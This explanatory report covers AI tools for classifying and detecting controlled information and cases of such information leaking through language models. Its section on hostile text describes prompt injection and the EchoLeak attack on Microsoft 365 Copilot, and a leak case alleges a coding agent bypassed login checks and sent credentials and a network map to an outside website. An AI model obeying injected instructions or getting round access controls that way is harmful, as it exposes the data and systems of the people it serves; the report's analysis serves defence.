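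### The nuclear detector

The detector that Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) looks only for worrying conversations about nuclear weapons, which it separates from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic announced it on August 21, 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

The NNSA and Anthropic could not simply exchange data, because the agency had to protect its secrets and the company had to protect its users' conversations. NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous information out of Claude models in a secure environment. The agency then wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic, which turned it into a detector. To test the detector, the company generated artificial prompts from NNSA examples (more than 300, according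 to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*), and the agency checked whether the detector labelled them correctly.

The detector caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Anthropic then ran it on a share of real Claude conversations, where it caught some of the company's testers, who did not know it was running. It also flagged people who were only discussing the news, when events in the Middle East had drawn attention to nuclear weapons. Another program, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, identified these news discussions as harmless.

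Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and considers the project "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the detector has nothing to protect if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

WIRED's *Anthropic Has a Plan* reports that the NNSA tested successive Claude models on a Top Secret Amazon cloud that the Department of Energy already used. This allowed people who knew the secrets to judge how close the models' answers came to them. Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb suggests that a model can produce a secret without having read it. The detector looks at what users ask, so it can flag someone seeking help with a weapon even if Claude's reply would be useless.

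Khlaaf's argument is stronger against the idea that the detector can recognise nuclear secrets as such. The detector's warning signs contain only what the government was willing to share with a private company, so it might classify a secret detail as ordinary metalwork. Its two labels also don't match the law, because it identifies a subject and perhaps an intention but doesn't determine whether anything is Restricted Data. For example, it may label a student's request for published details of a 1945 bomb "concerning" although the government declassified the information long ago.

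### What zero false alarms can mean

Zero false alarms in a small test does not mean a rate of zero. Anthropic did not say how many of its prompts were harmless, but its percentages allow an estimate. Suppose a share *h* of the prompts was harmless. The detector labelled all of those correctly, along with 94.8% of the rest, so:

*h* + 0.948 × (1 − *h*) = 0.962

This gives *h* ≈ 0.27, or about 80 harmless prompts out of 300.

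If a detector wrongly flags a share *p* of harmless prompts, the chance that it flags none of 80 is (1 − *p*)⁸⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3.7%, so the test rules out only higher false-alarm rates with 95% confidence. Even if all 300 prompts had been harmless, the limit would be about 1%. Both figures hold only if real conversations resemble the artificial prompts, and the flags on Middle East news suggest that they do not entirely.

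Even a false-alarm rate of 1% can be too high, because very few people ask a chatbot for help with a nuclear weapon. If one query in 100,000 is dangerous, ten million queries include 100 dangerous ones, and the detector would catch about 95 of them. The number of false alarms depends on how often it flags the other 9,999,900.

| Assumed false-alarm rate | False alarms in ten million queries | Share of flags that are right |
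|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | about 370,000 | 0.03% |
| 1% | about 100,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 49% |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector labels nearly every query correctly, but fewer than one in a hundred of its flags is correct. For about half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in 100,000. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, a test would have to run about 300,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm.

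The share of queries that are dangerous is also an assumption, and it is far higher in some settings. Suppose a missile manufacturer runs an equally accurate detector for technical data, and one in ten of its engineers' queries contains such data. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about 99% of the flags would be correct. A detector that is useless for a public chatbot may therefore work well inside a defence company.

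Additional checks can remove most false alarms. If a second program clears 99% of the false alarms in the 0.1% example and keeps 95% of the correct flags, about 100 false alarms and 90 correct flags remain, few enough for people to review. For this to work, the second program must make different mistakes from the first, which is more likely if it has extra information, as Anthropic's summariser does when it compares several conversations. Sariçiçek and Dener cite an older detector of company secrets that wrongly flagged 87.2% of documents from outside the company. Its designers added a second stage with more information about each document, and the rate fell below 0.1%.

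When only 1% of flags are correct, a flag may justify another automatic check, but it is a poor reason to report a customer to the authorities. A model that refused every flagged query would also turn away about a hundred harmless users for each dangerous one.

### Reviewing old secrets by machine

The State Department has let a program make real decisions about classified documents. Under the order on classified information, historically valuable records are declassified automatically after 25 years unless a reviewer finds a reason to keep them secret. The department's backlog of diplomatic cables was growing too fast for people to read them all, so its data scientists trained the program on reviewers' past decisions about cables from the mid-1990s.

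The program, which is not a chatbot, gives each cable a score between 0 and 1. A low score means the cable resembles ones that reviewers released, and a high score means it resembles ones they withheld. Cables below 0.1 go into the "declassify" group, cables above 0.9 go into the "withhold" group, and people read the rest. The American Historical Association points out that the program does not understand the information it sorts.

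In a trial on more than 78,000 cables from 1997, the program agreed with human reviewers about 96% of the time, an official told Government Executive (2023). That figure is less impressive than it looks because the department eventually declassified its own information in 98% of the following year's cables, so a program that released everything would have matched its decisions on that batch 98% of the time.

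*Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024) gives more informative figures for the 1998 cables, from two rounds of checks on samples of the program's decisions. In the first round, reviewers agreed with 99.9% of the releases and 86.9% of the decisions to withhold. After the team retrained it, the program could decide 92% of the cables without help, up from 61%. In the second round, reviewers agreed with 99.5% of the releases but only 58.1% of the decisions to withhold, far below the 85% the team had expected.

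Stehle and colleagues attribute the fall in agreement to reviewers who had misread the declassification guidance, and say it recovered after the department explained its policy again. If so, human error caused much of the apparent machine error. Any study that scores a model against reviewers' decisions has this problem.

People checked every decision to withhold, so mistakes in that group did little damage. Wrong releases are more dangerous, but reviewers checked only a sample of the releases and disagreed with 0.5% of them. The program released 91% of the batch, so that rate implies wrong releases of about 0.45% of all the cables. The department finally withheld about 2%, so for every four or five cables it kept secret, it may have released one that a reviewer would have held back. That estimate rests on about ten disagreements in a sample of 2,037, some of which may again have been the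 reviewers' mistakes.

By June 2024 the program had reviewed 450,000 cables and cut the number that people had to read by 80%, according to the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024). The department keeps people involved partly because the subjects of cables change, and a program trained on cables from 1995 may not recognise what was sensitive in 2001.

Twenty-five-year-old cables are also an easy test, because most of their contents are no longer sensitive, whereas a detector that screens employees' prompts has to catch current secrets. The Maryland laboratory also objects to programs that produce only a score, because a reviewer cannot see the reason for it. It would prefer a separate small model for each ground for secrecy, so that a reviewer could see which ground applied and engineers could repair one model without replacing the rest.

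### Applying a legal exemption

Freedom of information law offers a more direct test of legal judgement. US agencies may withhold internal advice that is "predecisional" (given before a final decision) and "deliberative" (expressing opinions or recommendations). Like military secrets, this kind of advice has a legal definition that depends partly on context.

Larooij and Graus (2026), in *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, asked two language models to find deliberative advice in 4,502 sentences from Clinton White House documents. Human annotators had marked 29% of the sentences as deliberative regardless of context. One model, a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, is small enough to run offline on a single graphics card. With only a one-line question, it found 46% of the deliberative sentences. When Larooij and Graus also gave it the legal definition, told it to reason in steps and showed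 it five examples it had previously got wrong, it found 80%, but almost half of the sentences it flagged were not deliberative. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap commercial model, did about as well as this with the one-line question alone.

They also had several copies of the small model check one another's answers. This made the model more cautious, and the simplest version of the setup found only 40% of the deliberative sentences.

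An agency that relied on the best small-model result would release one deliberative sentence in five unless a person caught it. The annotators also made the task easier by marking only sentences that are deliberative in any context. In a real request, exemption can depend on facts that aren't in the sentence. The same recommendation may be exempt if an official wrote it the day before a decision, but not if the agency later adopted it as policy.

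### Export codes and patients' names

An exporter of dual-use goods or technology has to find the right entry on the Commerce Department's control list, and the entry's code helps determine whether a licence is necessary. Many entries depend on numbers, like the 400 MHz threshold in an example from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, so a model given only the phrase "high-frequency component" doesn't have enough information to classify the item. A model given the full specifications can compare them with the list, but it still has to choose one of many narrowly defined entries.

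That step appears to be difficult. In TorchSight, the tuned model chose the right subcategory less than half the time, even with only 51 labels to choose from. Some of those errors are easy to prevent, because ordinary software can reject a code that does not exist, and retrieval can give the model the text of the relevant entries. A wrong code that does exist is more dangerous because it looks normal on a shipping form. A careful exporter would treat a model's answer as a suggestion and check it against the list.

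Current models recognise medical documents fairly easily. In Dobrovolskyi's test on 100 real clinical transcripts, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all scored 100%. TorchSight scored 82%, but it labelled the other 18 transcripts as personal data and mentioned HIPAA in its explanations, so it still identified them as sensitive.

De-identification requires much more than that, because a program has to find every identifier in the record. Suppose a clinical note contains 20 identifiers and a program has a 99% chance of finding each one. If the errors are independent, the program has about an 82% chance of finding all 20 (0.99^20), so nearly one note in five would still contain a name, a date or a record number. At 99.9% per identifier, about one note in fifty would, or 2,000 notes in a collection of 100,000. Real errors tend to cluster, since a program that misses an unusual surname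 once will often miss it throughout the note.

A program told to delete anything doubtful may also delete diagnoses, because "Parkinson" can be a patient's name or a disease. A note without its diagnosis is of little use to a doctor. A hospital therefore has to measure both missed identifiers and wrongly deleted medical terms on its own notes before it relies on such a program. For HIPAA, the measure that matters is the share of notes that still contain any identifier.

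### The Pentagon's ACME pilot

The Defense Department wants software to help manage the classification of new information. On October 5, 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools the Air Force developed, be given a small trial within six months. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that if the trial succeeds, ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all the department's original classification decisions.

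Feinberg's memo says the current procedures cause incorrect classifications that trap useful data in separate systems. An Air Force notice in August described hundreds of officials who use outdated programs, make many errors and often classify too much, as well as a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Intelligence Community News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI* adds that the Air Force wants to share data fast enough for joint operations, and that it gave companies one week to respond.

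ACME's legal role will depend on what "automated" means in practice. A program can suggest an original classification decision, but only an authorised official can make one. Most classification work is derivative, meaning that an employee who writes something new has to work out which existing decisions apply to it. A complete and current database of those decisions would help, because they cannot be determined from the text alone. A program could look up whether the responsible official had classified a radar's range as Secret instead of guessing from the wording. Gelbard and Hamilton recommend a similar approach, in which a model retrieves the official classification guidance before it chooses a level.

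Josh Wallin, a fellow at the think tank Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that automation could reduce mistakes and that the memo's concern about excessive classification was justified. He also warned that an AI system could misclassify information faster than people do, and that allies with weaker computer security might then receive it. An adversary could also piece together a secret from many items the system had released one at a time. Declassification programs that score each document separately would struggle to detect this.

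The Pentagon did not immediately say which AI models the trial would use, and it is unclear how accurate ACME is. The department had begun introducing the system by late November, judging by Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026). Feinberg's deadline for the first small deployment is early April 2027.

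## How controlled information has leaked through language models

Most known leaks happened because an employee pasted text into a chatbot or a company left its records open to strangers, and did not require a clever attack. Controlled information leaks through a language model when the model or the service around it passes the information to a person or computer system not authorized to have it. By this definition, a Secret paragraph in a chatbot's logs has leaked even if nobody reads it, but an ITAR drawing on an American server has leaked only once it is exported.

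Controlled information can leak through a language model in several ways. A user may submit information to a service that is not allowed to hold it. A provider may expose stored conversations. An assistant that searches an organisation's files may show an employee documents the employee has no permission to see. Hostile text in an email or on a web page may cause an assistant to send out information it has access to. A model can also reproduce text it memorised in training, but that depends on how an organisation trains its models and keeps them separate.

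### The acting head of CISA

In the best-documented government case, the acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Madhu Gottumukkala, uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, according to four Department of Homeland Security (DHS) officials who spoke to Politico. CISA is the part of DHS that defends civilian federal networks. DHS blocked ChatGPT for most employees at the time, out of concern that sensitive information could end up outside federal systems, but Gottumukkala had asked for special permission to use it soon after he became acting director in May, and got it. TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026) retells the officials' account.

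None of the documents was classified. ClearanceJobs (2026) notes that they were CUI under an older label, and they would probably fall under one of the registry's procurement categories.

Security sensors detected the uploads and raised several automatic alerts in the first week of August alone. The sensors seem not to have blocked the uploads, since the officials described documents that had already reached ChatGPT. Senior DHS officials then reviewed whether the uploads had harmed government security or broken department policy. Gottumukkala went through the material with them and met with CISA's chief information officer, Robert Costello, and its chief counsel to discuss the proper handling of such documents. Under DHS policy, consequences can range from retraining to the loss of a security clearance. The department has not published the outcome of the review.

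Marci McCarthy, CISA's director of public affairs, replied that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place" and that his use was "short-term and limited". She said he last used it in mid-July 2025, under a temporary exception that some other employees also had. Hansen, a reporter for the government technology site MeriTalk, points out that this conflicts with alerts in August. One of the dates may be wrong, or the sensors may have reported the uploads late. McCarthy did not explain what the controls were. They could have included an account setting that stops OpenAI from training on conversations, or been little more than the sensors.

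Politico's sources were anonymous, and one of them said that Gottumukkala had "forced CISA's hand" to get ChatGPT and then abused it. Some officials may have wanted to make Gottumukkala look bad because he had recently tried to remove Costello from his post. But the agency confirmed that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT and did use it, and McCarthy did not deny the uploads in the published remarks.

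Senator Grassley (2026), the Republican chairman of the Judiciary Committee, sent Gottumukkala eight questions on February 5 and gave him two weeks to answer. Grassley asked whether the reporting was accurate, why Gottumukkala had wanted the public version, what "short-term and limited" meant in practice, what guidance he had received, whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove the uploaded documents, and whether Gottumukkala was still using public ChatGPT for government work. Grassley also requested a copy of each document and an unredacted copy of the review.

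No reply appears to be public. In June, Grassley wrote to CISA again about a different leak and still called the ChatGPT episode "allegations". Gottumukkala had left the agency by then; Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026) reported in late February that he was moving to DHS headquarters. According to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA acting director moved to new DHS role* (2026), a senior DHS official praised him for "a remarkable job in a thankless task", so the department did not present the move as a punishment.

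How much damage the uploads did is unknown, and some commentators have overstated it. Other users could get at the contents only through later training or an exposed chat, so it is not generally true that information placed in a commercial model "becomes accessible to all", as Ross Coffman, a retired general who runs Forward Edge-AI, told ClearanceJobs. Coffman made a stronger point when he said that a chatbot makes it easy to combine CUI documents into something that needs Secret protection.

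The leak that prompted Grassley's June letter was arguably worse and involved no language model. A contractor's employee reportedly kept CISA passwords and cloud keys in a public repository on GitHub, a code-sharing website. Some of the keys still worked 48 hours after the repository went offline.

### Other employees and contractors

The most famous early case comes from Samsung, which allowed engineers in its chip division to use ChatGPT in March 2023. Korean media reported three leaks within about three weeks. Two employees pasted in source code related to chip-making equipment to get help correcting or improving it, and another submitted a meeting transcript to get minutes. Samsung first limited the length of prompts, then in May banned ChatGPT and similar tools on company devices. The leaked material was a trade secret. South Korea also restricts exports of some chip technology, but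 no authority appears to have said that those rules covered this code.

Government cases outside the United States mostly involve personal information. In March 2025 a contractor for the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority, an Australian agency that helps flood victims, uploaded a spreadsheet with more than 12,000 rows to ChatGPT. The spreadsheet held the names and contact details of up to 3,000 people and some health information. The state government told the public in October, almost seven months later, and said it had no evidence that anyone had published the data.

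In the neighbouring state of Victoria, a child protection worker entered personal details about a case into ChatGPT to draft a report for a court that was deciding whether a young child could safely stay at home. The report described a doll, which the child's father had allegedly used for sexual purposes, as a sign that the parents were providing age-appropriate toys. In an investigation published in 2024, the state's information commissioner treated the inaccurate report and the disclosure to OpenAI as separate failures, and ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar services. The error did not change the court's decision about the child.

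In 2025 the Dutch city of Eindhoven examined a 30-day sample of traffic and found that its staff had uploaded many files containing residents' personal data, including documents about children in care, to public AI websites. The city blocked the websites and asked OpenAI to delete the files. Grassley asked about this kind of deletion request in the CISA case.

The Dutch data protection authority reported in 2024 that an employee of a general practice had entered patients' medical data into a chatbot, against the practice's rules. The US health department does not appear to have announced a HIPAA penalty for text pasted into a chatbot.

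### A coding agent on a Pentagon network

In the cases described so far, a person chose each piece of text to submit, but an agent can pass on information that its user never looked at. In October 2026 WIRED reported that a contractor for the consulting firm Accenture had connected a Defense Department system used by several intelligence agencies to a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The system runs on NIPRNet, the department's internet-connected but heavily protected network for unclassified information.

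Bot Mutiny's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Pentagon System to Personal Claude Code Account* (2026) summarises allegations from WIRED's unnamed sources that the contractor gave Claude Code their own login details so that it could write code and start cloud servers automatically. This gave the agent administrator access and let it bypass the normal login security checks. While using outside tools, the agent appears to have sent the login details and a map of the network to another company's website.

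凤凰网's *美媒曝五角大楼安全事故* (2026) adds that the system held controlled unclassified information (CUI) and that Defense Department staff were barred from using Claude at the time. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had already flagged the outside website as high risk because a flaw in it could let attackers feed instructions to coding agents and steal credentials. Nobody has reported such an attack, and it is unclear whether the website kept what it received. The agent ran for two months before anyone noticed, as Constantin's *Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (2026) also emphasizes.

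Accenture said that the allegations "were thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit", and that it had met its legal and contractual duties. It did not say who had investigated. The Defense Department declined to comment. All the later articles rely on WIRED, so they are not independent evidence. The specific details make the story plausible, but it remains an allegation.

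If the account is right, the stolen credentials are a more serious problem than the loss of any one document, because a password lets its holder return for more. Some CUI may also become classified when combined. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker, gave WIRED the example of the location of dangerous materials and the weak points of the building that stores them. Developers also test some code on NIPRNet before moving it to classified networks, so an intruder could try to hide a back door in it. WIRED found no evidence that either had happened.

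### Stored chats that strangers could read

A provider can expose a user's information even if the user follows every rule. In March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations, and OpenAI took the service offline to fix it. Payment details of about 1.2% of paying subscribers may also have been visible to others for several hours.

The Chinese company DeepSeek had a larger exposure in January 2025, when security researchers found one of its databases open on the internet without a password. The database held more than a million records, including text that users had typed, according to The JAG Reporter, a US Air Force legal journal. The researchers could read users' conversations, so others may have read them too, but nobody has shown that anyone did. DeepSeek closed the database after the researchers alerted it. American officials were already worried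 about DeepSeek because it stores data in China.

Shared links have exposed conversations without any break-in. ChatGPT let users create a public link to a chat and tick a box to let search engines find it. In July 2025 journalists found about 4,500 of these chats through Google, many with personal details, and OpenAI withdrew the option within days. The next month Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok users had pressed a share button but got no warning that search engines would list the page. Some of the conversations included medical questions, uploaded files and at least one password.

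HIPAA would not protect most of these medical questions, because patients typed them in themselves. It could cover a doctor's shared chat about a named patient, and export controls could cover an engineer's shared chat about a missile part. A page on the open web, unlike an entry in a provider's log, is immediately available to foreign readers.

### Assistants that search too widely

Workplace assistants use retrieval, so they depend on the search software to enforce each user's permissions. In an example from Fortune (2026), an intelligence analyst asks how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf, and the assistant finds the answer in a private library of classified reports. If the assistant used a report that the analyst had no permission to see, the information would leak within the organization, and outsiders might never learn of it.

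In 2025, Asana, which sells project management software, had a bug that could let users at one company see another company's information. The bug was in a feature that let AI assistants read customers' project data. Asana told about 1,000 customers that they might be affected and switched the feature off for almost two weeks. It reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the bug.

In January 2026 Microsoft discovered that Copilot was summarising emails labelled confidential in users' Sent and Drafts folders, even though their organisations had set a policy to prevent this. Microsoft said that nobody saw anything they weren't already allowed to see, which would make this a mild case. But an organisation may use such a policy because Copilot is not authorised to process certain material. If a contractor had relied on the policy to keep controlled unclassified information (CUI) out of Copilot,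 the fault would have caused a spill even if nobody new saw the information.

A more harmful case occurred at an Ontario hospital in 2024. A doctor who had left the hospital still had a regular meeting of liver specialists in a personal calendar because the hospital had forgotten to cancel the invitation. When the doctor installed Otter, an AI note-taking program, it joined the video meeting by itself, recorded the discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to 65 people, 12 of whom no longer worked at the hospital.

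### Hostile text in a document

A language model receives instructions and documents as one stream of text, so it can mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction from its user. An attacker can exploit this by sending an email that contains commands for the model, a technique called prompt injection. If the model can read private files and send data over the internet, the commands may lead it to send out the contents of those files.

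In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot called EchoLeak. An attacker only had to send an email. If the recipient later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email and pass information from the recipient's files to the attacker, without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the weakness before it was disclosed and said no customers had been affected.

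EchoLeak shows that the route works on a widely used product, but not how often criminals or spies use it. No public report appears to confirm that anyone has stolen classified information, technical data or patient records this way. A theft would be hard to notice because the assistant would be using its normal permissions and the employee might see an ordinary answer.

### What caught the leaks

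| Case | Rules that applied | What brought it to light | Harm shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, 2023 | Trade secret law | Internal checks, then the press | None |
| Victorian child protection, 2023 | State privacy law | Signs of ChatGPT in the report's wording | A misleading court report |
| Dutch general practice, 2024 | EU data protection law | The practice's duty to report | None published |
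| Ontario hospital, 2024 | Provincial health privacy law | The emailed summary | Patient details reached former staff |
| DeepSeek database, 2025 | Depends on what users typed | Outside researchers | Researchers could read chats |
| New South Wales contractor, 2025 | State privacy law | Unclear | None found |
| CISA, 2025 | CUI rules | Automatic alerts, then the press | None published |
| Indexed chats, 2025 | Depends on the user and the content | Journalists | Strangers could read chats |
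| Copilot and labelled emails, 2026 | Depends on the email | Microsoft | None, according to Microsoft |
| Accenture contractor, 2026 (denied) | CUI rules | Discovery after two months, then the press | None confirmed |

Eindhoven's traffic check and the CISA alerts are the clearest examples of an organisation finding the problem through its own monitoring, but in both cases the files had already gone. Monitoring also covers only the employer's network, so an employee who photographs a page and uploads it from a private phone will not trigger an alert.

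Nobody has reported that a model objected in any of these cases, but this is weak evidence that none did, because most of the conversations are unpublished. The contracting papers at CISA carried a visible marking, so ChatGPT could in principle have questioned the upload, though it would have had no information about the director's special permission. A warning would also have come too late to prevent the leak, because the provider receives the text before the model starts to answer. An agent, however, could prevent a leak by refusing to send a password to an outside website. When WIRED asked about the Accenture case, Anthropic pointed to its usage policy, which forbids unauthorised attempts to get around login checks and monitoring. The reports do not mention whether Claude raised any concern during the two months.

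### Classified information and ITAR data

No government or company appears to have publicly confirmed that an employee put classified information or ITAR technical data into a public model.

The closest case is a warning to American bomb disposal technicians in early 2026 against uploading sensitive material to AI systems. The technicians use a military library of instructions for making weapons safe, which includes controlled unclassified information (CUI) and classified material. An adversary could learn from it which of its weapons the United States knows how to take apart. DefenseScoop's *Military warns EOD techs against uploading ‘highly sensitive’ bomb disposal data* quotes internal correspondence suggesting that some users "may be attempting" to upload material from the library. A Navy spokesperson confirmed the warning but said there were "no known incidents" of this.

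The warning covered the Pentagon's own approved AI platforms as well as commercial ones. Approved platforms also have limits. The Department of the Air Force protected its former chatbot, NIPRGPT, to a standard suitable for CUI, but barred users from entering ITAR data, such as missile drawings.

Secrets that had already leaked are a partial exception to the lack of confirmed cases. Developers who collect text from the open web may well have collected some of the leaked diplomatic cables that Sariçiçek and Dener used in their tests. Such cases provide little evidence about whether cleared employees are careless with chatbots, because the secrets were public before any model received them.

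### Why the known cases are a minimum

The pattern in the public record probably reflects disclosure laws more than where leaks happen. Most confirmed cases involve personal data held by public bodies, which often have to tell a regulator or the people affected. Defence contractors report cyber incidents involving CUI to the government, not the public, and agencies handle classified spills internally. WIRED's sources alleged that Accenture did not at first report its case to the government. The founder of a Washington IT firm told the magazine that contractors have a reason to stay quiet, because they can lose work if they admit an incident.

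In April 2026 the State Department settled with GE Aerospace for $36 million over 116 ITAR violations, including unauthorised exports of technical data to China. According to SecureWorld's *Do GE's ITAR Violations Expose a CMMC Blind Spot?* (2026), the company had reported the violations itself. The case has no known connection with AI, but an engineer's upload of controlled data to a chatbot would probably also come to light through the company's own report, if the company noticed the upload at all.

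Even the official totals are incomplete. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Justice Department had pursued at least 11 ITAR cases involving defense services from 2013 to 2021. Justice officials told GAO this was probably an undercount, because their databases do not track ITAR violations separately and prosecutors often charge people under other laws. The State Department had still not finished the improvements GAO recommended to its own violation records.

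Auditors also depend on agencies to provide records. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, September 2026) describes a review of how the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, DOGE, had used data at six agencies. GAO could not establish the full extent of the team's access or whether it had followed security rules, and two agencies challenged GAO's authority to investigate. An inspector trying to count chatbot uploads could meet the same resistance.

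Sometimes the records do not exist. In August 2025 Microsoft fixed a flaw that let Copilot summarise a file without leaving the usual entry in the audit log. A company that searched its logs from before the fix might find no sign that an employee had read a detailed summary of a document. Small health disclosures are also hard to find, because the US health department's public list of breaches includes only those that affect 500 people or more, which would exclude a nurse pasting one patient's note into a language model.

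Surveys could help fill these gaps, but many come from companies that sell a solution. In one cited by ITPro, 49% of workers admitted to using AI tools at work without approval. The survey was by BlackFog, which sells software to stop data theft and so benefits if the figure is alarming. More importantly, unapproved use doesn't necessarily involve a leak. The 49% would include an employee who asks a chatbot for a birthday message as well as one who uploads a patient's chart.

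The Victorian information commissioner had better evidence, though only for one organisation. Network records showed that almost 900 employees of the child protection department, about 13% of its staff, had visited ChatGPT's website in the second half of 2023. The records did not include what they typed. The department also reviewed a year of cases from the unit that produced the misleading court report, and found signs of possible ChatGPT use in 100 of them. Investigating one confirmed disclosure therefore turned up many possible ones, but the signs were stylistic, and staff may have written some of those reports without ChatGPT.

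In *Trust No Bot* (2024), Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues examined conversations from a free chatbot whose users had agreed to let researchers publish their chats. Personally identifiable information appeared in 48% of the translation requests and 16% of the requests to edit code. In both kinds of request, people paste in an existing document, as Samsung staff did with their code. The chatbot's users had accepted publication, and may have been less careful than a defence engineer or more careful than someone who expects privacy.

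## Government clouds and disconnected classified networks

Staff at agencies that block public chatbots still have reports to summarise, so the US government has put commercial models on computer systems that are allowed to hold controlled information. Some of these systems are commercial data centres with extra security, and others have no connection to the internet. They differ mainly in where the machines are, who maintains them and how users reach them.

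### The ladder of authorisations

FedRAMP is the lowest level of approval for government cloud services. An assessor checks the provider against a list of security controls, more than 300 for the Moderate baseline and more than 400 for High. Approval covers a particular service, so a company with an approved storage product can't assume that its new chatbot is approved too.

The Defense Department adds its own "impact levels". Level 2 is for public and other low-risk information. Levels 4 and 5 cover CUI, and level 6 covers Secret information. The department merged levels 1 and 3 into the others in 2015. Top Secret systems are outside this scale, and the intelligence agencies accredit them under their own procedures.

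| Authorisation | Information allowed | Where the machines are | Who may maintain them | How users connect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP Moderate | Most civilian CUI | No general rule | Screened staff of any nationality | Internet |
| FedRAMP High | Unclassified data whose loss could do severe harm | Places under US jurisdiction | Screened staff of any nationality | Internet |
| Impact level 4 | Military CUI | The US or military premises | Screened US persons, or others under escort | The military's unclassified network |
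| Impact level 5 | More sensitive CUI and unclassified national security systems | As level 4, kept apart from non-federal customers | As level 4 | As level 4 |
| Impact level 6 | Secret | Cleared facilities in the US or on military premises | US citizens with a Secret clearance | The Secret network |
| Top Secret | Top Secret | Accredited facilities | US citizens with a Top Secret clearance | A separate Top Secret network |

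The largest change is between levels 5 and 6, because level 6 systems have no internet connection and the provider's ordinary support staff cannot access them. All of these rules concern the hosting environment, so a model running on a level 6 system can still give wrong answers about a Secret report.

### Government clouds that stay connected

At levels 4 and 5, a model service works much like a commercial one. An officer's question travels over NIPRNet, the military's unclassified network, and passes through a security gateway to a data centre that the provider reserves for government customers. The provider's engineers can log in remotely to fix a fault or install a newer model, and they receive error reports and usage figures. The contract, rather than any physical barrier, determines what else the company may collect.

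In July 2025 ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for years to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems at levels 4 and 5. The engineers were not allowed to log in themselves, so they sent commands to "digital escorts", Americans with clearances who entered them. Many escorts knew much less about the software than the engineers did. One escort said they could not really tell whether a command was malicious.

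Microsoft said the engineers had no direct access to customer data and that it had told the government about the escorts. ProPublica later found that a security plan the company submitted in early 2025 described escorted access but did not mention China. Microsoft stopped using China-based staff for this work within days of the first report. The department then barred cloud vendors from using personnel in adversary countries and required escorts to have enough technical knowledge for the job. Congress put a similar ban into law that December.

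Nobody has shown that the engineers stole or damaged anything. The arrangement may not have released technical data under the export rules, since potential access alone is not a release. It was still a serious weakness. If an escort ran a malicious script on a cloud that hosts a language model, the script could copy thousands of stored conversations. The system's US location and authorisation would not prevent this.

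### How a disconnected deployment works

Vendors cannot log in remotely to a disconnected network, so government staff and cleared contractors have to do by hand much of what a hosted service does automatically.

Setting up a model on a disconnected classified network begins with installing specialised chips in a cleared building. There must be enough chips for the busiest hour, because the network can't use capacity in a commercial data centre. The vendor then packages the model's weights with the program that runs them and all the supporting software. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A cleared courier can carry the drive in, or staff can send the files over a one-way link, which is built so that no data can travel back.

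Inside, staff check the vendor's digital signature, which shows whether anyone altered the files on the way, and scan the software for malicious code. Neither check can reveal everything the model learned in training, such as a hidden tendency to behave differently when a prompt contains a certain phrase.

Installers also have to disable or redirect every function that normally contacts the vendor, including licence checks, crash reports and automatic updates. A government official must then authorise the whole system before anyone puts classified information into it.

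Once the service is running, prompts, retrieved documents, replies and logs all stay on the network. The government controls the logs and decides how long to keep them. The vendor's usual safety team doesn't receive flagged conversations, so the government has to look for misuse itself unless the vendor has employees with security clearances on site. OpenAI says its cleared staff will remain involved in its work on the Pentagon's classified networks.

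Reporting a fault is harder than installing the model. If the model misreads a Secret document, the prompt that shows the mistake is also Secret, and most of the vendor's engineers are not allowed to see it. Someone has to write an unclassified description of the problem, and an authorised reviewer has to approve it before it leaves the network. The corrected model then arrives by courier or one-way link, and staff repeat the checks. Drives that have held classified text stay classified until staff destroy them or erase them by an approved method.

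### Microsoft's Top Secret GPT-4

In May 2024 Microsoft described an early system of this kind, a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 that it had put on a disconnected cloud for US intelligence agencies. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) reports that the project took 18 months and included overhauling an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa. About 10,000 people could in theory use the model, but the intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit it. By April 2025 Microsoft was advertising its OpenAI service as authorised for every US classification level.

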